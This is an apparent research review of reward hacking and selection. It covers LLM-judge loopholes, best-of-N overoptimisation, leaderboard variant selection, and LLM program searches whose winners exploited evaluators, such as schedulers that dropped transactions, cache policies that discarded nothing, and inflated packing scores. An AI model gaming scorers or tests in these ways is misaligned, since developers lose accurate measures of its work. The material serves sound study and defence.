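The training recipe can matter more than the seed. Runs using four problem orders that Deng and colleagues chose with their simulator reached the onset of hacking 97 per cent later on average than runs using four standard orders. A model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset earlier, so a developer can't infer the exploit rate of finished runs just by testing the initial model.

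### Why some seeds find an exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer one explanation for why results differ between seeds. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with another language model as the only judge of its answers. Some judges accept junk, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The model learned to produce such junk in 12 of the 36 main runs. On hard problems, it exploited one judge in all three seeds and another in only one.

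In this experiment, Lyu and colleagues first taught the model to produce 14 kinds of junk at different rates, and they varied those rates, as well as the random numbers, from seed to seed. The split between seeds is therefore partly due to the design.

Multiplying how often the starting model produced each kind of junk by how often the judge accepted it gives the expected number of rewarded junk answers per training step. In all 12 exploited runs, the model first learned to exploit the kind with the highest expected number. No kind with an expected number below 1.92 was exploited within the 300 steps of training. Above that level, doubling the number roughly halved the time before exploitation began. One judge was exploited by only one seed, and that was the only seed that had started above 1.92 with that judge.

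Whether a run learns to exploit a loophole should therefore depend on the seed when a typical run has just enough time to learn it, but not when the loophole is very easy or very hard to find within the training time.

Six smaller runs compare seeds more fairly, with two seeds at the same rates in each of three conditions. In every condition, both seeds found the same exploit first, but in one condition they ended up with different exploits. One seed kept its first exploit, a type of junk that the judge had accepted on 61 per cent of problems before training. The other switched to a type that the judge had accepted on 90 per cent. The second exploit would probably rank higher by the judge's score, so selection can favour the more effective exploit even when every run has found one.

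### Runs that differ in more than the seed

Selection can also act on variation that comes from differences in model size and other settings. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards. On five of them, true performance fell as the agents became more capable. In one, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway and earned reward for high average speed. Small models merged normally, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. This kept the motorway traffic moving fast but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

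Pan and colleagues labelled 74 agents across five settings as acceptable or problematic. They judged 38 to be problematic, and the share in each setting ranged from 30 to 75 per cent. These shares don't measure how often different seeds produce an exploit, because the agents differed in size and the count leaves out ambiguous cases. But the larger agents tended to have higher rewards and worse true performance, so a developer who trained several sizes and kept the one with the highest reward would often have picked a problematic agent.

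Pan and colleagues also found a bug in the Atari game Riverraid. They had rewarded agents for surviving without shooting, and some agents learned to stop the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it. Pan and colleagues don't report how many did so.

### How many seeds it takes to find out

Common advice on the number of seeds can mislead someone looking for exploits. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The margin of error on the average score shrank from about 90 per cent of the average with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. The paper concludes that further seeds add little on most tasks. That may be true for average scores, but if an exploit occurs in one run in ten, five seeds have a 59 per cent chance of missing it.

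*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) shows how testing only a few seeds can mislead. With one training method, all three seeds in the first trial escaped a common failure, but when the researchers extended the test to eight seeds, two got stuck. A developer would need 29 seeds for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an exploit that affects one run in ten, and 149 for one that affects one in fifty.

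## Measurements of the gap as more candidates are compared

Generating an answer takes far less compute than a training run, so most measurements come from best-of-N selection among answers. An easy-to-run scorer, the proxy, rates N answers to each question, and a better scorer grades the highest-rated one. Repeating this with larger N shows whether the selected answer's true quality keeps rising along with its proxy score.

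The same large pool of answers can be reused for each N. OpenAI describes averaging over every subset of size N from that pool, as in the calculation for the penalised *HackTrace* seeds.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Most of this work follows *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges because human grading would have cost too much. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained to predict the results. Each proxy then picked among answers from a language model, and the gold model graded the picks.

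The average gold score R first rose and then fell, following the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends down later. The researchers chose this formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers. They then tried 60,000, and the formula predicted the result well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. They attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because hard selection favours answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

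The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so a small change in d means a large change in the number of answers. A peak at d = 2 corresponds to about 150 answers, and a peak at d = 3 to about 22,000. The curve is also flat near the top. If the peak is at 150 answers, drawing ten times as many still gives 94 per cent of the maximum gain, and a hundred times as many gives 78 per cent. By contrast, in the probability model where exploits always win, going from 8 runs to 35 removed nearly all the gain.

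Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as much new data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The location of the peak may depend mainly on the proxy, although two model sizes are limited evidence.

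One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, a small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest. Among a hundred, its top answer was a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado answer at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, so these curves measure how far the two models disagree and may understate how far the selected answers are from what people want.

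### Four possible shapes

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain the rise and fall by ranking all possible answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest. As N grows, the winner tends to come from further up this ranking, so the curve depends on how true reward changes along it. They distinguish four shapes:

| True reward along the proxy's ranking | Effect of a larger N | Their name for it |
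|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | The winner keeps improving | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls near the top | The winner improves, then gets worse | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises near the top | The winner gets worse, then improves | Reward grokking |
| Falls throughout | The winner gets worse from the start | Immediate decline |

Their toy example has the second shape. True reward climbs to 1 at the 92nd percentile of the proxy's ranking, then drops to 0 at the top. Their formula gives an average true reward of 0.19 for a single answer, 0.68 for the best of 12, 0.27 for the best of 100, and 0.19 again for the best of 156. The proxy ranks most answers sensibly, and selection fails only because it concentrates on the few at the top.

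The curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove that it has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. Suppose that answers between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the ranking, and between the 99th and 99.1st, are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. Average true reward then falls from 0.10 with one answer to 0.01 with ten, rises to 0.04 with a hundred and drops to almost nothing with a thousand. The claim holds if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. Otherwise, a developer who has found one peak can't assume that the curve keeps falling after it.

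Khalaf and colleagues tested which shapes occur in practice by training small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons and using them to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They trained each proxy with four seeds, on clean labels and with 25 per cent label noise. The rise and fall sometimes appeared with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with noise and clearer when the proxy had less data.

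More training data did not always move the peak to a higher N. With some proxies, the selected answer got worse from the first extra candidate. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy's errors may appear sooner when it is trained on more data, but this is a guess and does not fit well with the earlier finding that more data reduces overoptimisation. A few curves, including some for proxies trained on 80,000 comparisons, fell or stayed flat and then rose at high N.

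Khalaf and colleagues propose selecting less greedily. In "soft" best-of-N, an answer's chance of being picked grows exponentially with its proxy score, so the top-scoring answer is the most likely to be picked but not certain to be. An algorithm called HedgeTune uses a sample of answers with known true rewards to set how greedy the choice should be, or to set N itself. In one test, they generated 60,000 summaries of a Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5 per cent. From about 50 candidates upwards, well-tuned soft selection achieved roughly 10 per cent more true reward than always taking the top scorer. Problems would be expected at about that number, since a group of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including an answer from the corrupted top 5 per cent. The method requires some true scores, which a developer could also use to check the winner.

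### How much data limits the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how high the peak can get. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used the proxies to choose among up to 8,192 answers. According to their theory, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence, so once K exceeds log M, adding candidates doesn't help unless the proxy gets more data. More data also helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 per cent.

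The measured peaks followed this pattern closely, even when random noise flipped a third of the labels. But the exact formula is still uncertain, because with the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

The theory also explains why gains stop, but not why they reverse. Its proof uses a proxy whose score for each answer is the best possible estimate of that answer's true reward, given the comparisons. With such a proxy, choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger set can't lower the expected true reward. The decline in other experiments must come from proxies that are overconfident about unusual answers.

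### Marking down unusual answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to correct that overconfidence with a method called "caution". They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract its prediction error from the answer's score.

They tested this on reasoning problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, so they didn't need a second reward model to judge the answers. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard contains a mix of reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best N and then with 512 answers.

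| Test | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell by nine-tenths between the best N and N = 512. This decline is much steeper than the one in the original formula, so going past the peak can greatly reduce accuracy.

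"Caution alone" ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical answer. With 512 candidates, this worked better than picking the highest-rated answer on all three tests, and better than combining the two methods on two of them. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates fell from 81.0 to 74.9 per cent at the same penalty strength.

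Caution relies on exploits being rare. It should work for a model that produces an exploit by chance once in a thousand answers, but not for one that has learned to exploit the scorer during training, because that model's typical answer is an exploit.

### When best-of-N is the best choice

In an earlier theoretical analysis, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N can be worse than more elaborate selection rules. They analysed average true reward and assumed that the proxy's squared error was small. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reply that the finding depends on how one measures success. They use the win rate, which is the chance that the chosen answer beats a random one from the same model, and assume only that the proxy usually agrees with the truth about which of two typical answers is better. They prove that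 best-of-N is optimal under these conditions if N is well tuned.

The proviso matters a great deal. Suppose the exploits that always win, which make up 2 per cent of answers, are truly worse than every honest answer. A proxy that misjudges only these exploits still ranks 96 per cent of random pairs correctly. Selecting with it raises the true win rate from 50 per cent to 76 per cent at seven candidates, but lowers it to 14 per cent at a hundred. High agreement on typical pairs is therefore a poor guide to how many candidates can safely be compared.

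Sriraman and Block accept that a large N still leads to reward hacking. They propose a variant in which the developer has to choose a limit on how far selection can concentrate on answers that are rare under the original model, and they prove that the variant's performance doesn't decay as N grows.

Win rate is a sensible measure for chatbots, where people mostly compare answers, but it is less suited to measuring exploits because it counts an answer that loses narrowly the same as one that does serious damage.

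### Tests that pass wrong programs

Some selection rules accept the first answer that passes a check instead of ranking all the answers. To study this, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write programs until one passed a set of unit tests. They used two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and then ran the accepted programs through much more extensive tests.

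Retrying can't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Suppose that on a hard task, one attempt in a thousand is correct and one in a hundred passes despite being wrong. Someone who keeps trying will almost certainly get a program that passes, but ten times out of eleven it will be wrong. However many attempts are made, accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. This limit was lower for weaker models, and several couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

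The first few attempts mostly solve the easy tasks, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. Stroebl and colleagues measured this trade-off by giving one point for a correct program, nothing for giving up, and a penalty of zero to eight points for a wrong program that passed. When the penalty was above zero, the best limit on attempts was often five or fewer, and it was zero for weak models with high penalties. These results come from models available in 2024. Stronger models produced fewer false passes in the same experiments, so the best limit is probably higher for current models.

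A pass-or-fail check is less dangerous in one respect than a scorer that ranks. It gives a wrong program that passes the same result as a correct one, so on any one task, the share of wrong programs among accepted ones stays the same however many attempts are allowed. With a ranking scorer that gives exploits higher scores, their share keeps rising as N grows. The usual remedy for both is a better check, and Stroebl and colleagues recommend investing in more accurate verifiers. They also note that the problem would have been invisible if they had used the original tests both to accept programs and to report results.

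### The best of 27 private variants

Companies also select among whole models. The website Chatbot Arena rates models using votes from visitors, who enter a prompt and choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

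Singh and colleagues ran simulations and submitted private variants, and conclude that choosing the best of N systematically raises ratings. Luck alone would have this effect. The highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would exceed its true rating by about two standard errors on average. If each variant received 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the top one would win 51.8 per cent of its contests on average instead of 50. With 300 votes each, it would win 55.8 per cent. This advantage would disappear if the site discarded the private votes and rated the released model only on new ones.

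A variant that scored well because it pleased voters would keep its advantage if it were rated again. The variants may have differed in length, tone or formatting, and some may have suited the voters without being more useful. Singh and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models can learn something specific to the Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. But this experiment tested the effect of training rather than selection, and the higher win rate could reflect real skill at answering Arena-style prompts.

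The case for noise inflation is strong because it follows from the publication rule itself. It is plausible that selection also favoured variants that exploited voters' tastes, but the evidence for this is less direct. Separating the two effects would require grading all 27 variants, including the rejected ones, on an independent test.

Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. If a provider tested only three variants in total, the expected inflation from luck would drop from 2.0 standard errors to 0.85. Publishing every score would help more, because readers could see how many variants a provider had tested and discount its rating accordingly.

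Singh and colleagues disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They also acknowledge that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out models in development. After they raised concerns in late 2024, the site's organisers published a policy promising to show all models to voters at a consistent rate, but the researchers report that disparities continued.

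### From answers to runs

A developer choosing among runs has far fewer candidates than these experiments did. On a curve that peaks at about 150 candidates, ten candidates give 83 per cent of the maximum gain and are well short of the decline. But the peak came at only 12 candidates in the toy example from Khalaf and colleagues, at five or fewer in many of the programming experiments, and at two among the penalised *HackTrace* seeds.

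Luck matters less when choosing among training runs than in best-of-N sampling, provided that the test is large. Best-of-N picks a new winner for every question, so each choice rests on a single noisy score, whereas a run's score averages over many tasks. If ten equally good runs each pass about half of 1,000 independent problems, the top score will exceed the true pass rate by only 2.4 points on average. With 60 problems, the excess is about 10 points.

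Averaging doesn't remove an exploit that works on every task, and in this case the comparison with answers is too optimistic. Suppose that 2 per cent of candidates use an exploit and that these always score highest. Choosing the best of ten answers to each question then selects an exploit on 18 per cent of questions, scattered among good answers. If developers instead each choose the best of ten runs, 18 per cent of them get a model that uses the exploit wherever it works, and the rest get a model without it. The average is the same, but the affected developers have a much worse product. They are also more likely to notice the exploit if they check a sample of the model's work.

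The candidates also differ in how they were trained. In the answer experiments, the model hadn't been trained against the proxy used to score its answers, so exploits appeared only by chance. Training runs have often been optimised for something close to the selection score, so their curve could start near its peak or already be falling.

Measuring that curve directly would require one large batch of runs with the same recipe and an independent grade for each. A hundred runs would be enough to estimate the result for every smaller N, using the same subset calculation that works for answers. The estimates would become less reliable as N approached a hundred, because nearly every subset would have the same best-scoring run.

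## Audits of program searches that keep the top scorer

In program search, a language model repeatedly edits code to raise the code's score. Large batches of these runs do exist that share a recipe and have an independent check. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran such searches with 40 seeds per setting and then checked whether the winning programs did the task. The runs produce programs instead of trained networks, but developers rank them and keep the best, as they do with training runs.

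Each run begins with a simple program. The search picks a parent, usually a high-scoring one, and shows it to the language model along with a few other programs from its archive. The model proposes an edit, and an evaluator runs the edited program and scores it. The search then adds the program to the archive, where it can become a parent. After a fixed number of rounds, the run returns its highest-scoring program.

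Selection therefore happens both within and across runs. Within a run, scores determine which programs are used to produce new ones, much as they determine which models' weights are copied in population-based training. Across runs, the developer keeps the highest-scoring program from any seed. With 40 seeds and 200 rounds each, that is the top scorer among 8,000 candidates.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, calls exploits a frequent failure pattern. One participant found that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve exploiting verifiers that checked a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, only at separate points. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a program for balancing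 load between the many "expert" parts of a language model scored well by giving 97 per cent of them zero weight. But individual cases are weak evidence of how often an exploit ends up as the top scorer.

### The scheduler that skipped 297 transactions

Oved and colleagues at IBM Research compared three search methods. OpenEvolve keeps an archive and several sub-populations, AdaEvolve is an adaptive variant, and EvoX, introduced in *EvoX* (2026), also revises its own search strategy during the run. The researchers ran each method with 40 seeds on each of five tasks, 600 runs in total, and used the language model gpt-5-mini throughout. As a control, they sampled 8,000 programs for each task by showing the model only the task description and no earlier attempts.

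The largest apparent advantage came from AdaEvolve on transaction scheduling. This task has three workloads of 100 transactions each, and a program scores higher the sooner its schedule finishes. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, or 5.06 times the control's score. It had scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297. The evaluator checked that each schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained every transaction in the workload.

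The researchers then went through each run in order and credited it only with its best program that placed all 300 transactions. They re-ran a program only if its score beat that of the best valid program so far, which took about six re-runs per seed instead of 200. AdaEvolve's advantage over the control fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04. Choosing a search method by its top score would have favoured AdaEvolve by a wide margin, although it was no better than the others when only valid programs counted.

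### The chance that best-of-k picks an exploit

A companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on the transaction schedulers. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds ended with a program that schedules only one transaction per workload. OpenEvolve's best program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in the third. The audit found three exploiting seeds in total and none under EvoX, so the third must be OpenEvolve's.

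The exploits had the highest scores under both methods, so best-of-k picks one whenever an exploiting seed is among the k. Counting all the possible groups of k seeds gives these chances, in per cent:

| Seeds (k) | AdaEvolve | OpenEvolve | EvoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 24 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 44 | 25 | 0 |
| 20 | 76 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Researchers in this field often run only one seed, but even 40 seeds leave a lot of uncertainty. Two exploits in 40 seeds are compatible with exploit rates from 0.6 to 17 per cent. The chance that the winner of ten new AdaEvolve runs is an exploit could therefore be anywhere from 6 to 84 per cent.

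The two exploits also distort AdaEvolve's average. Single AdaEvolve runs average 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploiting programs scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, the lowest of the three methods. The exploits would have barely changed a median.

Exploits were more common on one of the other tasks and absent on two. The table counts the seeds whose own best program failed the check. The Cloudcast task is to find a cheap plan for broadcasting data, and the PRISM task is to find a scheduler for servers that run language models. The other two tasks are geometry problems. Seven of the 120 Cloudcast winners could not be rerun, so the Cloudcast counts are out of 113.

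| Task | What the exploiting programs did | Exploiting seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Left out transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Delivered no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Misstated the transfer price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | Served as few as 2 per cent of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | None found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle | None found | 0 of 120 |

PRISM's score adds the success rate to a measure of how lightly the servers are loaded. The success rate contributes at most 1 point to a typical score of about 26, so a program loses very little by failing nearly every request. Oved and colleagues filtered out such programs before comparing the methods. They report that without the filter, best-of-k would have returned such a program under all three methods.

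The audit doesn't break down the 22 exploiting seeds by method. If every method had the same 18 per cent exploit rate, and the exploits outscored every honest program, the best of five seeds would be an exploit 64 per cent of the time, and the best of ten 87 per cent of the time.

The program that scores best in its own run may not score best across runs. The two Cloudcast programs that delivered no data had the best scores in their own runs, but neither ever had the best score in its group of 40. The worst-case formula would have overstated the danger in this case.

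### From one program to a third of the population

In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, scheduling just one transaction per workload, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. The control's best program scored about 4,200, so none of its 8,000 programs can have used this exploit, and the true rate without selection is probably below 1 in 2,700. More than a third is a far higher rate, although this was the worst of 120 runs.

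The control doesn't show that evolution is more likely to discover the exploit. The 120 runs made 24,000 proposals in total, and two runs found it. If independent sampling found it at the same rate, a pool of 8,000 programs would contain no examples about half the time. The evidence that evolution spreads the exploit is much stronger, because once it had appeared, the search kept choosing parents that contained it.

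### Searches that stayed clean

EvoX ran 40 seeds of 200 rounds each, and all 40 winning transaction schedulers placed every transaction, even though the evaluator had the same loophole. Keeping the top scorer from any number of these seeds would have been safe, and the top scorer overall was the best valid scheduler of the three methods.

It is less clear that EvoX avoided the three exploits because of how it searches. If three exploits fell at random among 120 runs, any given method would have none of them 29 per cent of the time. EvoX also had an exploit elsewhere, on Cloudcast, where the simulator calculates a plan's cost from network data that the program submits, so a program can understate the prices. The top-scoring EvoX program did this, and removing it cut the method's advantage over the control from 1.08 to 1.05. Re-running the program did not expose the exploit, because the simulator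 repeated the same mistake. It was found only by comparison with the real network.

That program may also explain part of a result in *Evolution or Illusion?*, where EvoX ranks last on Cloudcast with one seed and first with forty. After the audit, EvoX is slightly behind AdaEvolve when both have the same number of proposals.

The two geometry tasks are better evidence that selection can be safe. In circle packing, a program places circles in a square without overlaps to maximise their total radius. In the Heilbronn problem, it places points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The evaluators check the finished arrangement. None of the 240 winners failed the audit, although the model, search methods and number of seeds were the same as on the other tasks. The Heilbronn runs also beat the control by 23 to 28 per cent at equal cost,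 the largest genuine gains with gpt-5-mini, so strong selection improved results on a task where the score was hard to fake.

The results also vary with the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with gemini-2.5-flash, all 118 transaction schedulers they checked were complete, but three Cloudcast winners reported incorrect prices. The difference in transaction scheduling could be chance. If the two models were equally prone to the exploit, all three incomplete schedulers would come from gpt-5-mini about one time in eight.

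### Cache policies that discarded nothing

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to save memory in language models. A language model stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt, and an eviction policy decides which tokens' data to discard. They wanted to discard most of this data and still have the model answer questions about long prompts correctly.

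Four runs started from the same program with different search settings. The winning programs from two runs scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 that the model scores with no tokens discarded. The similarity made the researchers suspicious, and they found that both programs kept every token. The original code moved the k most important tokens to the end of a list and returned only those. An edit had deleted the few characters that cut the list to length, so the program returned the whole list, and the evaluator didn't count the tokens.

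When the researchers restored the missing characters, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The winners of the other two runs scored 28.9 and 20.6. Keeping the top scorer was certain to select an exploit, but one of the exploiting programs was also by far the best of the four once repaired. Choosing randomly between the two top scorers and then repairing the choice would give 47.6 on average, compared with 36.2 for choosing randomly among all four. The exploit completely hid this difference because a policy that keeps every token gets the same score however it ranks them, so selection can't improve the ranking.

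In a longer run, the exploit displaced a good program. At round 1,073, the leading program scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 scored by the researchers' own best policy. At round 1,264, a program from another lineage took the lead with 95.6, again by returning the whole list. The search did not keep the earlier program in its population. Poudel and colleagues discarded the later result and reported the earlier one. Only one of three planned runs of this length finished, which is too few to estimate how often this happens.

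Comments in the code marked the part that the language model was supposed to edit, and the function that returned the list was outside that part. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and the software didn't enforce them. Restricting edits may help more generally, since *Let the Barbarians In* reports that exploits are more frequent and subtler when the model can rewrite whole files than when it can make only limited edits. Poudel and colleagues also changed their evaluator to reject a program as invalid if its list is the wrong length. This is safer than giving the program a low score, because an invalid program never enters the archive and can't become a parent.

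### Barring suspected exploits from parenthood

A length check stops one known exploit. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tried a more general filter in a search system called Vesper. After the evaluator scores a program, a second language model reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper doesn't use flagged programs as parents for new ones.

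The researchers tested this on packing 26 circles, with two runs per condition and the same token budget for each. Two models took turns writing the programs, with and without access to a database of past attempts. The smaller model also checked the programs in every condition. The table shows the share of programs it flagged, averaged over the two runs, and the better run's best valid score.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Flagged (%) | Best valid score, with filter | Best valid score, no filter |
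|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6 | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 7.8 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0 | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0 | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without the filter, the larger model's top-scoring program had a recorded total radius of more than ten billion. The best previous packings reach about 2.636, so this was plainly an exploit, and the researchers excluded every score above 3 before comparing results. No such program remained at the top in the filtered runs, so the filter protected the final choice, but on this task a simple ceiling on the score would have done so too.

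The filter didn't lead to better packings. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved the larger model's results, but their table shows that filtered runs tied with unfiltered ones without the database and scored slightly lower with it. Checking also uses tokens, and without the database the larger model produced an average of 338 programs with the filter and 452 without the filter. With only two runs per condition, the small differences in score could easily be due to chance.

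The unfiltered runs found surprisingly good packings, given that the search should have concentrated on programs with scores in the billions. The valid programs may have appeared before the exploits or survived in one of Vesper's five sub-populations. The paper doesn't count the exploits in the unfiltered runs, so it can't show how much the filter slowed their spread. It also doesn't compare the flags with human judgements, so it can't show how many exploits the checker missed or how many valid programs it rejected.

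Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. Their figures fit this, but they cover only two models on one task. The smaller model's best scores without the filter were all plausible, so it produced no exploit with an absurd score, though less obvious exploits may have gone undetected.

Circle packing was also one of the clean controls in the IBM study. The problem is the same, but Vesper's language models work in a folder that contains the evaluation code, and its evaluator evidently accepted impossible scores. The exploit rate therefore depends on the evaluator and the models' permissions as much as on the task.

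### Overfitting without an outright exploit

A program can also get the top selection score because it fits the visible tests unusually well. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs from four search systems. Some tasks were programming-contest problems with both public and private tests, and the search used only the public ones for selection. The researchers scored 30 combinations of run and problem on the private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems.

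On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. Selection by public score evidently hurt ShinkaEvolve and helped OpenEvolve, but this difference could not be seen from the public scores alone.

The same runs suggest that barring a single program may not keep its exploit out for long. In the median run, about 30 per cent of the lines the language model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The researchers also repeated the prompts behind 36 record-breaking programs. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but it typically recovered about three-quarters of the score with a different one. If exploits behave like other improvements, a parent program that has produced one exploit could well produce another.

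### Programs compared with trained networks

Choosing the best-scoring seed works the same way for networks as for program searches, so the best-of-k calculation applies to them too. The exploit rates don't carry over, because they depend on how language models edit code and on flaws in particular evaluators.

The selection within runs is less similar, because descendants inherit code that the language model can read. The model might detect that a scheduler leaves out most of its transactions and repair it, whereas a gradient update cannot diagnose a flaw in this way. But a complete schedule scores about a fifth as much as the exploit, so the repaired program would rank far lower and have few descendants. The model could also detect the flaw and deliberately preserve it, since its task is to raise the score.

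Readable code makes exploits much easier to remove. Poudel and colleagues could find the missing characters, put them back and measure how good the rest of the policy was. A network's exploit is spread across its weights, so there is usually no single part that a developer could correct by hand. The developer would have to train the network further or use another run, if one without the exploit still exists.

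## Choosing runs with a second, independent test

To find a run that never learned the exploit, a developer needs a test on which runs that use the exploit score worse than runs that don't. How useful the test is depends on whether training has already optimised for it and on how the developer chooses among the runs that pass.

### Saving the test for finished models

In the earlier example, one model in ten is good, and a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of good models and 90 per cent of bad ones. Of 100 finished models, 9 good ones and 9 bad ones pass, so half the models that pass are good. The developer discards the other 82, including one that is good.

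The claim that training against the test would leave the share of good models near one in ten assumes that the test is easy to evade. If it is, a bad model would need only a small change to its weights to pass, and training would make that change.

As an analogy, someone who wants to give £1 million to a French speaker might stop people in the street and ask them to translate a phrase. The first person who can do it probably speaks French. But if a poster round the corner has already announced the prize and the phrase, the first person to arrive may have looked up the translation.

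People who favour saving the test for choosing between runs accept that it can't make up for a shortage of good models. If only 1 per cent of models are good, and good models are just twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes is good about 2 per cent of the time. Several weak tests together might work as well as a strong one. Suppose good models pass each test 80 per cent of the time and bad models 40 per cent, with independent errors. A model that passes seven such tests is good 56 per cent of the time. But only about one model in 270 passes all seven, and four out of five good models fail at least one.

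The Alignment Forum user dil leik og objects that it is too simple to call keeping the test out of training fundamentally better, because ordinary training objectives already overlap with such tests and so there is no untouched starting point to preserve. A change in training should be judged by how it affects both the share of good models and the share of bad ones that pass.

Training on the test can therefore be the better choice even if it makes the test useless for choosing between runs. If it made every model pass but raised the share of good models from 10 to 60 per cent, the developer would need only one run and would do better than the 50 per cent from saving the test. If it raised the share to only 30 per cent, saving the test would be better, provided the developer could do enough runs to get one that passes. With three runs, there is a 55 per cent chance that none passes the saved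 test.

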